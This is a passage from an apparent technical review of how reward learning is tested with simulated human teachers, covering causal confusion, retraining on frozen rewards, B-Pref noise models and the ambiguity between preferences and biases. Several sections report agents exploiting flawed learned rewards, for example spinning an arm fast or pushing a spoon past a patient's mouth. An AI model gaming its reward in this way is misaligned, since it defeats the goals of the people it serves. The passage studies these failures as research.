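Freire and colleagues suspected a wider problem, caused by taking the clips from the current policy. Suppose the agent reaches a very good state for the first time. The estimate for that state is arbitrary, so it is probably lower than the estimate for some decent state the agent already knows. Training then steers the agent away from the new state, no more clips show it, and the estimate never improves.

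They tested three possible fixes. Slowing the policy's training, which keeps its behaviour varied for longer, helped only modestly on Branching. Making 10 percent of the actions random while collecting clips gave the most stable results, with returns on every task either similar to the original's or much higher. A bonus for situations that had rarely appeared in comparisons also helped on Branching, but the agent did badly on two tasks with large state spaces, probably because it explored too much. A complicated environment would have combined the bonus's gain and loss into a single score.

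In another task, the agent had to reach the centre of a small grid while some of its inputs were pure noise. Preference comparison did better on average with 50 noisy inputs than with 5 or 500, apparently because some randomness stops the policy from settling too early. A researcher who tested only 5 and 50 noisy inputs might have wrongly concluded that the method copes well with noise.

### Evidence that fits two explanations

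In the tasks above, a better method would have succeeded with the same teacher, but in InitShift, another of the DERAIL tasks, no method that learns from the demonstrations can do better than guess. The agent moves down a tree by turning left or right twice, ending at one of four leaves worth +1, −1, −1 and +2 from left to right. The expert starts at the root and turns right twice to collect 2. The learner starts one step down the left branch, so it can reach only the +1 leaf and the −1 leaf beside it, neither of which appears in the demonstrations.

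The expert's choice shows that the last leaf is worth at least as much as each of the others. It gives no information about which of the first two is better. Compare the true reward with a version that swaps those two leaves:

R₁ = (+1, −1, −1, +2)
R₂ = (−1, +1, −1, +2)

Both rewards predict the same demonstrations, so even a million demonstrations couldn't distinguish them, and a learner that settles on R₂ has a regret of 2. The same demonstrations would be enough for a learner that started at the root, because both rewards lead it to the last leaf. Whether a gap in the evidence matters therefore depends on where the learner will use the reward.

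Several methods did worse than guessing. They learned a reward for actions as well as states, and because the expert always turned right, they learned that turning right is good. On the learner's side of the tree, turning right leads to a reward of −1. Comparing the two leaves on that side once would show which is better, and preference comparison was the only method Freire and colleagues tested that succeeded.

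More realistic tests use the same principle, with two explanations that fit the training evidence but predict different behavior in a later situation. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always on the right. Running to the right and getting the coin are indistinguishable until someone moves the coin. Researchers call it causal confusion when a learned reward relies on a feature that merely accompanies what the person wants.

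In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), Tien, He and colleagues tested preference-based reward learning in three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target with a jointed arm, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on someone's arm. They replaced between 0 and 100 percent of an expert policy's actions with random ones, which gave 324 runs of very different quality. They then ranked the runs in all 52,326 possible pairs by their ground-truth reward. They checked the learned reward on another 1,770 comparisons from 60 new runs of the same kind.

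| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success rate after training on the learned reward | Success rate after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The high accuracy rules out the simplest explanations, such as a network too small for the task. Poor reinforcement learning isn't the cause either, because in the reaching task the policy trained on the learned reward collected 45 points of that reward, while the expert's policy collected only 3. Under the true reward, the first policy scored −43 and the expert's scored −6. Training had therefore found a behaviour that earned a high learned reward, which was spinning the arm very fast. High speed and high reward were slightly correlated in the training runs, and the learned reward reflected that correlation.

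The feeding task shows how two rewards can agree almost everywhere in the data. Let d be the spoon's position in centimetres along a line through the patient's mouth, negative in front of the mouth and positive behind it. The patient wants the distance |d| to be small, so one suitable reward is −|d|. In front of the mouth, −|d| equals d, so a reward of d fits just as well there. Ten centimetres behind the mouth, −|d| is −10 but d is +10. Most training runs approached from the front, and the robot learned to move the spoon past the mouth towards the back of the patient's head.

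In the feeding task, more data raised the success rate from 6 percent with 780 comparisons to 44 percent with 7,140 and 60 percent with the full set. In the scratching task, the rate never exceeded 1 percent, although the network received every number needed to calculate whether the robot had scratched. Performance rose sharply when Tien and colleagues added an input that recorded whether a scratch had happened. High accuracy followed by a bad policy thus seems to have resulted partly from too little data in the feeding task, and from the network's failure to compute the relevant feature in the scratching task.

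In a separate feeding experiment, Tien and colleagues also removed inputs from the reward network. The robot succeeded 97 percent of the time when the network had all the relevant information and 4 percent of the time when it had none about the food. Without that information, the robot moved the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. An agent trained on the true reward without seeing the food still succeeded 99 percent of the time, so the missing inputs impaired reward learning but hardly affected the movement itself.

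When a simulated user followed the Boltzmann rule and mislabelled about 3 percent of the comparisons, the resulting rewards led to much worse policies than those from a perfect user, even though they were at least as accurate on new comparisons. The EPIC distance was just as misleading when Tien and colleagues measured it on the training data for the feeding task. The reward from the error-prone user appeared closer to the true reward, at a distance of 0.136 compared with 0.165 for the perfect user. On the situations that the trained policies reached, the order reversed, with distances of 0.164 for the error-prone user and 0.130 for the perfect one.

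### Training a new agent on the old reward

Accuracy on new comparisons did not reveal these faults, and the score of the agent trained alongside the reward can fail to reveal others. In the maze experiment by Gleave and colleagues, that agent did well while new agents trained on the same reward did badly. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) made this check systematic in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They learned a reward from simulated comparisons, froze it, trained a new, randomly initialized agent on it, and scored that agent by the ground-truth reward.

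In one experiment, McKinney and colleagues used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They learned every reward from 2,000 comparisons, but varied how long the original agent trained while the answers came in, from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each training length, they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each reward. The longer the original agent trained, the better it ran and the worse the new agents did. A researcher who looked only at the original agent would have chosen the setting that produced the least reusable rewards.

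A likely explanation, which McKinney and colleagues present as a hypothesis, is that the clips covered different ranges of skill. With 8 million steps, the original agent soon ran well, so most comparisons were between two clips of good running. With 1 million, the clips ranged from bad to good. A new agent begins by flailing, and the learned reward can guide it out of that phase only if the comparisons included some flailing.

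Their second experiment shows the problem more directly. In a 20-by-20 grid, a wall with a narrow gap separates an inside half from an outside half, and the agent earns reward for staying inside. The original agent spent nearly all its time there, so the comparisons contained little about the outside, and the reward network assigned some outside cells high values for no reason. Some new agents did better than the original, but almost as many got close to zero reward. When McKinney and colleagues used the average of five networks instead of one, every new agent did at least as well as the original. Five networks seldom make the same mistake in the same cell, so averaging lowers the falsely high values, and it barely changed the original agent's score.

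People often want the learned reward for later use, for example to train a better algorithm or a robot with a different body. These failures may not matter to someone who only needs a robot that works in its training environment, since they can keep the original agent and discard the reward. McKinney and colleagues accept this, but argue that such a method should then be described as learning a policy, not a reward.

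The result of a retraining test also depends on how long the new agent trains. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applied the test to rewards corrected using feedback. New agents did almost as well as possible in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. But in the glucose simulation, performance got worse when agents trained for many more steps than the repair had used. The paper suggests training new agents for the same number of steps as during the repair, which avoids the problem but leaves the flaw in the reward.

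### Separating values from style

The idea behind CoinRun also applies to language models. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model attributes a user's choices to a moral value or to a superficial preference. A fictional user repeatedly chooses between two AI tools, for example always picking one that avoids harm and uses formal language over one that is fair and uses informal language. The test question then swaps the styles, so the model must predict whether the user will choose an informal tool that avoids harm or a formal one that is fair. The score, called the deep value generalisation rate, is the share of questions on which the model predicts the choice that matches the value. Random guessing would score 0.5.

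The benchmark uses 11 values and 20 superficial preferences, which crowdworkers had rated as shallow, in eight areas such as healthcare and finance. Each prompt contained 5, 20 or 40 of the user's choices followed by one question, and there were 12,000 questions in total. Nine models gave 104,725 usable answers, and the average rate was 0.30. No model reached 0.5, and larger versions did slightly worse on average than smaller ones. The models dated from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may behave differently.

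As in InitShift, the examples can't distinguish between the two explanations, because value and style predict the user's choices equally well. Unsurprisingly, the rate was about 0.30 whether a model saw 5 examples or 40. The benchmark measures which explanation a model defaults to when the evidence supports both.

A rate of 0.30 isn't clearly a failure. Someone who has chosen the formal tool 40 times in a row may simply like formality, and Ashkinaze and colleagues concede that the value-based prediction isn't always the reasonable one. But they point out that the rate rose only to 0.33 when they explicitly told the models to go by the deeper value. It fell to 0.25 when they asked the models to reason step by step, apparently because the models often focused on surface features in their reasoning.

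When told which value a user cared about, people picked the matching tool in 91 percent of 200 trials. Models were also accurate when told the values, so they seem able to apply a value but bad at inferring it from choices. In practice, value and style rarely coincide perfectly, and a few exceptions among the examples might be enough to show a model which one matters. The benchmark does not test that easier case, nor does it test models trained on a user's choices instead of shown them in a prompt.

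### Choosing worlds that fill the gap

If two rewards predict the same behaviour in one environment, an experimenter can look for another in which they don't. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner make this choice. It keeps a set of candidate rewards with a probability for each, and asks for the next demonstration in the environment T that solves

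max over T of [ min over π of E( V\*(R, T) − V^π(R, T) ) ].

V\*(R, T) is the best possible return in environment T under candidate reward R, V^π(R, T) is the return of policy π, and E averages over the candidates. The expression in the inner brackets is the lowest regret the learner can expect given what it knows. The rule selects the environment where that regret is largest.

Suppose the delivery robot assigns equal probability to a penalty of 0 or 20 points for each broken vase. In a building without vases, the same policy is best either way, so the expected regret is zero and a demonstration would be useless. In the building with the hall, policy A (10 parcels, 4 broken vases) would have a regret of 0 if the penalty is 0 and 50 if it is 20, an average of 25. Policy B (7 parcels, no broken vases) would have a regret of 30 or 0, an average of 15. The rule compares the lowest average regret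 in each building and chooses the building where it is highest, which here is the one with the hall. If the expert then goes around the hall, the robot can rule out a penalty of 0. The rule also avoids buildings where no policy can achieve anything, because every policy's regret there is zero.

Kleine Buening and colleagues tried this in a maze with three goals and patches of lava. The expert always walks to the nearest goal, so no number of demonstrations in a fixed maze would reveal the other two. When the learner could move walls, it found all three goals and the lava after three rounds of two demonstrations each. Randomly generated mazes failed to reveal all the goals, and some had no solution.

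In larger tasks, the learner could pick from 20 training environments. The researchers then used the reward it had learned to train new policies in 10 unseen environments. The table gives the returns in those 10 environments, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. Every method used 50 demonstrations.

| Task | Environments chosen by the rule | Environments chosen at random | One environment |
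|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with continuous movement | 71 | 53 | 52 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 |

Seeing several environments helped in most cases, but choosing them by the rule clearly beat choosing them at random only in the maze and Swimmer. In the other two tasks the differences are within the margin of error, so variety alone explains the gain there. Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that if the largest expected regret falls to zero, the average of the remaining candidate rewards leads to an optimal policy in every environment in the set. This guarantee doesn't extend to environments outside the set. Real people would also have to give a demonstration in each environment the learner chose.

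### Keeping every reward that fits

Most methods return a single reward even when many fit the evidence, which hides the remaining uncertainty. A method can instead keep every reward that fits. Let v be the value of a broken vase to the robot's user. If an optimal expert chooses policy B over A, then 100 + 4v ≤ 70, so v is at most −7.5. In a building with another route that delivers 8 parcels and breaks one vase, the same expert still chooses B, so 80 + v ≤ 70 and v is at most −10. If the expert then breaks a vase elsewhere to deliver three extra parcels, 30 + v ≥ 0 and v is at least −30. Together, these choices place v between −30 and −10, a range that contains the true value of −20.

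Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, extend this idea to demonstrators who make mistakes. Each demonstrator k comes with a declared limit ε, the most that their behaviour can fall short of the best possible. The learner keeps only the rewards R for which

max over π of J(π) − J(πₖ) ≤ εₖ for every demonstrator k,

where J is the expected return under R and πₖ is the demonstrator's policy. Since each new demonstrator can only remove rewards from the set, it never grows.

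If the person who chose B might have been up to 10 points short of the best, the conclusion weakens from v ≤ −7.5 to v ≤ −5. A wrong limit does more damage. Suppose a careless demonstrator cuts through the hall and loses 50 points, but the learner's limit is set at 10. The learner then requires 70 − (100 + 4v) ≤ 10, or v ≥ −10, and discards the true reward. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these limits may be unknown in practice, and suggest starting with generous limits and tightening them.

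One test of the approach used a grid with 20 portals that work as shortcuts. Each demonstrator knew only one portal, so none came close to the best policy, but together they covered all of them. The policy that was best under the learned reward fell short of optimal by 0.389 with one demonstrator and by 0.043 with 20. With a maximum-entropy method, the shortfall barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method gives high reward to whatever the demonstrators do most often. Another test used a small language model and five arithmetic tools, and each demonstrator again knew only one tool. The learned score ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 64 percent of the time with one demonstrator and 75 percent with all five, while the maximum-entropy method averaged 32 percent.

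The shortfall measured in the grid experiment is zero for a reward that gives every action the same value, although such a reward is useless. This reward also satisfies every demonstrator's limit, so the learner never eliminates it. Kim and colleagues therefore choose, from the rewards that remain, one that separates the demonstrators as much as possible from some clearly worse policy. This makes the result more useful, but the choice is the researchers' own, because the demonstrations fit the other remaining rewards just as well.

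### Faults that these tests can miss

A world can be too simple to contain the fault it is supposed to expose. McKinney and colleagues repeated their experiment with longer practice in a 10-by-10 grid and found no clear harm to the new agents. They suspect that an agent in such a small world either finds the best policy or fails completely, so it can't show the gradual decline they saw in HalfCheetah. A researcher who used only the small grid would have concluded that longer practice was safe.

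HalfCheetah also shows that passing one test is a poor guide to passing another. Tien and colleagues found causal confusion there only with the smallest set of comparisons. With more data, the learned reward rated the expert's policy about as high as the policy trained on it, or higher. They attributed this to the very simple true reward, which depends almost entirely on the robot's forward speed. Yet McKinney and colleagues saw their clearest retraining failures with the same kind of robot, using clips from an improving agent instead of a fixed and varied set.

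A test suite can also miss faults that its tasks don't expose. In the tests by Freire and colleagues, behavioural cloning, which copies what the expert did in each state, was close to perfect on many tasks but close to random on two, following a curve and sorting a list. Without those two tasks, the method would have looked excellent. Results may not even carry over to another implementation of the same method, as the three versions of GAIL show.

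The teachers in that suite also never made mistakes, so a method can pass all ten tasks and still fail with a user who overlooks a broken vase, prefers whichever clip came last, or gives up on a task halfway through.

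## How the simulated human's mistakes are modelled

The easiest way to make a simulated human fallible is to have it err according to the Boltzmann rule, because most learners already model humans that way. The learner then has a perfect model of the simulated human, which no learner has of real people.

When the learner assumes the same error model that generates the simulated human's choices, it can also use the mistakes as evidence about the reward. Suppose the simulated human has β = 0.1 and compares clips that differ by one parcel, then clips that differ by one broken vase. It picks the better clip 73 percent of the time for the parcel and 88 percent for the vase. The learner converts these rates into log-odds, ln(P / (1 − P)), and gets 1 and 2. From how often the simulated human errs, it correctly concludes that a vase matters twice as much as a parcel.

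A second simulated human always knows which clip is better but presses the wrong key 10 percent of the time. It picks the better clip in 90 percent of both comparisons, so the log-odds are 2.2 for both the parcel and the vase. The same learner concludes that breaking a vase loses as much as delivering a parcel earns. Under this learned reward, breaking a vase to deliver an extra parcel makes no difference to the robot's score, but it actually loses 10 points. The second simulated human made fewer mistakes than the first, yet the learned reward was worse. Comparisons that trade parcels against vases would help, but the learner didn't need them when the simulated human's mistakes matched its assumptions. Testing only with a matching simulated human therefore overstates how well the method works.

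### The B-Pref teachers

Lee and colleagues wanted to test methods against several kinds of fallible teacher without telling the learner which kind it had. All six of their teachers come from one program. For a clip σ with H steps and ground-truth rewards r₁ to r_H, the program computes a weighted total

G(σ) = sum over t of γ^(H−t) · r_t.

The program then chooses between two clips by the Bradley-Terry formula, with G in place of the total reward, and swaps the answer with probability ε. The discount factor γ is the fraction of its weight that a step keeps for each later step in the clip. At γ = 1 all steps count equally, and at γ = 0.9 each step counts a tenth less than the next. Instead of choosing, the program gives no answer if neither clip's unweighted total reward reaches the threshold δ_skip, and it declares a tie if the two unweighted totals differ by less than δ_equal.

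| Teacher | Setting | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | β → ∞, γ = 1, ε = 0 | Always picks the higher total |
| Stoc | β = 1 | Errs mostly on close calls |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | Gives the wrong answer one time in ten, however clear the difference |
| Skip | δ_skip above 0 | Declines to choose between two poor clips |
| Equal | δ_equal above 0 | Declares a tie when the totals are close |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | Gives more weight to the end of the clip |

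Each teacher differs from the oracle in one setting, so a drop in performance can only come from that setting. Both thresholds rise as the agent improves. If the agent averages 800 points in an episode of 1,000 steps, a typical 50-step clip is worth 40 points, and each threshold is a tenth of that, or 4 points.

With a γ of 0.9, the myopic teacher is more short-sighted than readers might expect. In a 50-step clip, the last ten steps have 65 percent of the total weight and the first half has 7 percent.

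Lee and colleagues found that two standard methods did fairly well with the oracle, Skip and Equal teachers, but often did badly with Stoc and Mistake. Skip and Equal never give a wrong answer. On Quadruped, a hard task with a four-legged robot, these two teachers were even more useful than the oracle, which must pick a winner however small the difference. Softening the labels, a common remedy for wrong ones, helped only marginally.

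*RIME* reports results for PEBBLE, one of the two methods. The table shows average returns for two walking robots and the success rate for a robot arm with a hammer, each over five runs.

| Teacher | Walker | Quadruped | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 877 | 620 | 37% |
| Equal | 931 | 743 | 53% |
| Skip | 904 | 776 | 55% |
| Myopic | 763 | 623 | 48% |

With a Mistake teacher, PEBBLE scored 749 on Walker when 10 percent of the answers were wrong and 431 when 30 percent were, even though it received twice as many answers in the second case. Its success rate on a button-pressing task fell from 93 to 22 percent.

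Short-sightedness seems almost harmless by comparison. The loss on Walker is smaller than the standard deviation between runs (166 points), and there is no loss on Quadruped. But this may be because these tasks are a weak test of short-sightedness. A robot that walks steadily earns about the same reward at every step, so the last ten steps of a clip are a fair sample of the rest, and a myopic teacher will usually agree with the oracle.

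### Errors that cancel out and errors that don't

A task in which timing matters gives a different result. Suppose clip A earns 5 points and then 0, while clip B earns 0 and then 4. The ground truth prefers A, by 5 to 4. A teacher who halves the weight of the earlier step scores them as

A: 0.5 × 5 + 0 = 2.5
B: 0.5 × 0 + 4 = 4,

and picks B every time. A careless teacher who swaps one answer in ten picks A 90 percent of the time. If the experimenter asks each of them 25 times, the chance that most of the careless teacher's answers are wrong is less than one in a million. All 25 of the short-sighted teacher's answers are wrong, and a learner that assumes full attention becomes more confident of the mistake with each one.

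If A earns x early and B earns y late, the short-sighted teacher goes wrong only when y is between x/2 and x. An experimenter who happened to choose pairs with large differences would see no errors. A learner that knows about the halving can still learn from the teacher's answers, by taking a choice of B to mean only that y is more than half of x.

Evenly spread noise preserves the order of any two clips if the error rate is below 50 percent. But as the wrong-key example shows, it doesn't preserve how much better one clip is than the other, which the robot needs to know to make trade-offs.

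Some mismatches are harmless. If the learner assumes β = 1 and the true value is 0.1, it infers +1 per parcel and −2 per vase. Every reward is a tenth of its true size, so the ranking of policies stays the same. The ranking is preserved only because the person is equally unreliable about everything. Suppose instead that they look closely at parcels (β = 0.1) but barely glance at vases (β = 0.02). The log-odds are then 1 for a parcel and 0.4 for a vase, and a learner that assumes β = 0.1 for both infers +10 and −4. It values policy A, which delivers 10 parcels and breaks 4 vases, at 84, and policy B, which delivers 7 and breaks none, at 70. The robot therefore follows A, cutting through the hall, and earns 50 points less true reward than it would with B, even though the person favours the better clip in both kinds of comparison.

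### Errors that depend on the clips

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) tested such uneven errors systematically in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. They replaced the constant error rate with a function N(τ₁, τ₂), the probability that the teacher reverses the correct answer for that pair of clips. For example, the teacher might err on clips that look alike, or on clips whose joint forces differ a lot, because jerky movement is hard to judge.

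The learner in the main experiments was RIME, which tries to filter out wrong answers. It treats an answer as suspect if its current reward estimate makes that answer improbable, and reverses the answer if the probability is below one in 1,000. This can catch a careless mistake about an obvious difference. It helps much less when the teacher errs only where the estimate is undecided, because right and wrong answers then both have a predicted probability of 50 percent.

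The table shows RIME's average return over five runs when 30 percent of the answers were wrong.

| Where the teacher errs | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere, at random | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Similar clips | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Clips with different joint forces | 625 | 440 | 216 |
| Pairs the learner is least sure about | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| Similar clips the learner is unsure about | 369 | 295 | 156 |

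Random errors did the most damage on Walker and the least on the other two robots. The standard deviations range from 70 to 228 points, so many of the individual differences could be chance, but the drop from 473 to 182 on HalfCheetah is probably real. An error rate alone is therefore a poor description of a teacher. *RIME* concentrates on the Mistake teacher because it did the most harm in B-Pref and a solution to a hard case should carry over to easier ones. These results weaken that argument, because random mistakes were the least harmful kind on two of the three robots.

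Li and colleagues also compared RIME with three methods that don't filter answers. RIME came first in 6 percent of the comparisons on HalfCheetah, 37 percent on Walker and 44 percent on Quadruped. If the winner were picked at random from the four methods, RIME would come first 25 percent of the time. RIME therefore kept some of its advantage on Walker and Quadruped but lost it on HalfCheetah.

People may not make these kinds of errors. The most damaging errors in the HalfCheetah column depend on which pairs the learner is unsure about, which a real teacher can't see. They might still resemble human errors if people and learners find the same pairs difficult, a question Li and colleagues leave to future user studies.

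As a partial check, vision-language models, which take images and text as input, served as teachers. The smallest model gave the wrong answer 46 percent of the time on a task of balancing a pole on a cart. The agent still learned, with a return of −201, while random errors at the same rate led to −2,237. Most of the model's mistakes were about nearly identical images, where a wrong answer does little harm. But a larger model with 7 percent errors led to a worse return than random errors at that rate, −158 against −22. The larger models had only one run each, so that difference could easily be luck.

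### Other kinds of feedback

People can also rate, demonstrate or correct, and each of these needs its own simulated human. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* generates six kinds of feedback from the same ground-truth reward:

| Feedback | How the program produces it |
|---|---|
| Rating | Converts a clip's return into a score from 1 to 10 |
| Comparison | Picks the clip with the higher return and leaves out pairs that are nearly equal |
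| Demonstration | Records an expert policy |
| Correction | Runs the expert from the clip's starting point and keeps the result if it is better |
| Description | Gives the average reward of a group of similar states and actions |
| Descriptive preference | Compares two such groups |

Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally produced the best agents when feedback was error-free in ten environments, although demonstrations worked best for a swimming robot. Descriptions were also the least sensitive to noise, while ratings and comparisons lost more of their correlation with the true reward. These results suggest that comparisons, the usual choice, have no general advantage.

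However, the simulated human makes descriptions look easier to give than they are. The program sorts the data into thousands of groups and averages the true reward in each one. A person would have to understand what a group has in common and assign it a reward value, and the paper acknowledges that collecting this feedback from people would be difficult.

The ranking by sensitivity to noise also depends on the units chosen for the noise in each type of feedback. At a noise level of 0.2, the program adds an error with a standard deviation of about 2 points to each rating and shifts the states and actions in a demonstration by about 0.2 of their usual variation. It would take human data to tell whether a person whose ratings are off by 2 points out of 10 would also demonstrate a task that precisely. The paper describes its noise model as a simple assumption and suggests fitting it to such data.

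For comparisons, the program adds noise to the rewards before it picks the preferred clip, so most wrong answers involve clips of similar value, where mistakes matter least. Moderate noise sometimes even improved the trained agent, particularly with corrections, possibly because it kept the learner from giving too much weight to small differences.

### Preferences or irrationality?

In all these experiments the experimenter knows how the simulated human errs. A learner that has only a person's behaviour would have to work out the preferences and the errors together, and without further assumptions this is impossible. Armstrong and Mindermann proved it in 2018. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the proof in a line. Let a planner D be any rule that turns a reward r and a world w into a policy. The learner observes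 the policy π = D(w, r\*), where r\* is the person's true reward. Now take any other reward r′ and a planner D′ that ignores its reward and always returns π. Then

D′(w, r′) = D(w, r\*),

so r′ explains the behaviour perfectly.

There is a more natural pair of explanations that doesn't rely on a planner ignoring its reward, which may seem like cheating. Suppose a human courier always follows policy B and goes around the hall.

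| | A courier who succeeds | A courier who fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reward per parcel | +10 | −10 |
| Reward per broken vase | −20 | +20 |
| Planner | Picks the best policy | Picks the worst policy |
| Value of policy A | 20 | −20 |
| Value of policy B | 70 | −70 |
| Predicted choice | B | B |

Reversing the sign of every reward turns the best policy into the worst, so the two explanations predict the same behaviour in every building. Moving walls or adding routes therefore doesn't help the learner tell them apart, though it can distinguish two rewards when the learner knows how the person chooses. A robot will protect the vases if it accepts the first explanation and smash them if it accepts the second.

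Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't settle the question either, because each explanation consists of two numbers and a one-line planner. Armstrong and Mindermann make the same point in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. The ambiguity also appears in the Boltzmann formula, where changing the sign of both β and the rewards leaves every probability the same. Researchers rule out the second courier by assuming that β is positive, which means that people tend to choose what they want.

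That assumption seems safe for a courier, but ordinary mistakes are harder to classify. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. The student probably underestimated the work. A learner that attributes the behaviour to a weakness for short-term pleasure might instead infer that the student enjoys writing all night. It could then delete the draft so the student can enjoy writing it again.

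### Learning the bias from examples

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data, using weaker assumptions than a fixed human model requires. Both methods assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. The first also uses some tasks in which the person's reward is known. It learns the planner from those tasks and then uses it to infer the rewards in the others. The second, which has no known rewards, starts with a planner trained to imitate an optimal agent and then adjusts the planner and the rewards together.

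The test used random 14-by-14 mazes with seven squares that give positive or negative reward. The six simulated demonstrators were an optimal one, a myopic one, an overconfident one, an underconfident one, and two procrastinators, one of which foresees its own temptations. Each also had a version with Boltzmann noise. Every method received 8,000 demonstrations. The scores are the percentage of the maximum true reward that an agent gets by planning optimally with the inferred reward.

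| Demonstrator | Assumes an optimal person | Assumes a Boltzmann person | Learns from known rewards | Starts from an optimal planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 |
| Myopic | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 82.6 |
| Boltzmann | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 |
| Overconfident, with noise | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 |
| Naive procrastinator, with noise | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 |
| Average of all twelve | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 |

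Inference that assumed the person was optimal worked well until the person made random mistakes, when it could fail almost completely. Testing only with noise-free demonstrators, however biased, would not have revealed this failure. Learning how the person plans worked better on average than either fixed assumption.

The learned planner loses some accuracy because it is a neural network that only approximates planning. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact planner that assumes optimality, the score for the optimal demonstrator rose to 98.1. They conclude that the loss from approximation outweighs the gain from learning the bias. But this depends on the demonstrators. Averaged over the six without noise, the exact planner scores 96 and the method with known rewards scores 87. Over the six with noise, the exact planner scores 48 and the method with known rewards scores 92. The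 experimenters chose this mixture of demonstrators, and nobody knows what mixture would represent real people.

A further result illustrates the impossibility proof. When Shah and colleagues removed the optimal starting point from the second method, its average score fell from 86.4 to 2.6. Yet this version was the best at predicting what the demonstrators would do in mazes with the same rewards and different walls. For the optimal demonstrator, it predicted 72 percent of the actions correctly, while the exact planner predicted 26 percent. Part of that gap arises because several actions are often equally good, so a learner can predict the wrong one without being wrong about the reward. Still, the reward inferred by the best predictor was nearly worthless, which could be seen only by comparing it with the true reward. With real people, that comparison would be impossible and the accurate predictions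 would have looked like success.

A bias can even help a learner that knows about it. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives an example in which a rational person avoids a hole whatever the rewards are worth, so their route doesn't reveal which reward is larger. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. Shah and colleagues' results fit this idea, since the method with known rewards recovered more from the noisy procrastinator than from the optimal demonstrator.

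### How much a wrong human model costs

A small error in the human model can cause a large error in the inferred reward, which matters if no human model will ever be exact. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, and also prove that it can't happen if the person's behaviour meets a certain condition.

They describe the reward by parameters θ, with true value θ\* and estimate θ̃. The error in the human model is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the person's real policy π\* and the assumed policy π̃, which is zero if the two are identical and grows as the model gives lower probability to what the person actually does. For any environment with continuous actions, any set of demonstrations and any ε above zero, there is a person whose policy is within ε of the model in every state, whose most likely actions are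 the ones in the data, and for whom

‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² > ½ · (largest squared distance between two possible rewards).

If θ is a position on a scale from 0 to 1, the estimate is off by more than 0.7.

Hong and colleagues give the example of a person who picks a number between 0 and 1, where a low θ means that they like low numbers. Suppose the person likes low numbers but is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick from a very narrow range around 0.9. If the range is narrow enough, this hardly changes their overall behaviour, but a learner that sees them pick 0.9 infers that they like high numbers. The proof places such a quirk exactly where the data are, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

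Their positive result excludes such quirks by requiring both policies to be strongly log-concave in θ. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes them switch to vanilla. Under this condition,

E‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[KL(π\* ‖ π̃)],

where c measures how strongly the condition holds and KL is the divergence in the states the person visits. Halving the error in the human model then halves the bound on the squared error in the reward. The condition is not always true, and Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates it.

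For a short-sighted person, they also bound the divergence itself:

E[KL(π\* ‖ π̃)] ≤ 2 · |A| · R_max · |γ̃ − γ\*| / [(1 − γ̃)(1 − γ\*)].

|A| is the number of actions, R_max the largest reward, and γ̃ and γ\* the assumed and actual discount factors. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, an assumed factor of 0.9 and an actual one of 0.8, the bound is 50. For comparison, a model that guesses evenly among five actions when the person always takes the same one has a divergence of only ln 5, or 1.6. The formula guarantees that the error vanishes as the model improves, but at realistic values it says little about how large the error is.

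Researchers can measure the actual error in simulation. Hong and colleagues used small mazes in which the person chooses between a nearby reward of 1 and a larger one further away, and each move has a 30 percent chance of going in the wrong direction. Some simulated people were myopic, and others underestimated the chance of slipping. The researchers also used a game in which the player lands a spacecraft and the unknown reward is the position of the landing pad. These simulated people misjudged the engine's power or were still learning to fly. In every case, the error in the inferred reward grew gradually with the divergence between the assumed and actual human models, and small divergences never led to large errors.

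Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing the landing game and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers moved the learner's human model from near-optimal play towards this imitation, the reward estimate steadily improved. This is stronger evidence than results from invented biases because the errors come from real people. However, the imitation blends ten players into one, and the reward is a single number. A household robot's reward would need many numbers, and a bias could shift one of them without much effect on the rest of the person's behaviour. The researchers also assume that enough correct data would identify the reward, so their guarantee doesn't cover the two couriers.

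### People who misjudge what the AI did

The people in the landing game were wrong about physics, but a person who gives feedback can also be wrong about what the AI did. In one task that Li and colleagues used, a robot arm pushes a football into a goal that sometimes hides the ball almost completely. A vision-language model or a person may then miss the ball.

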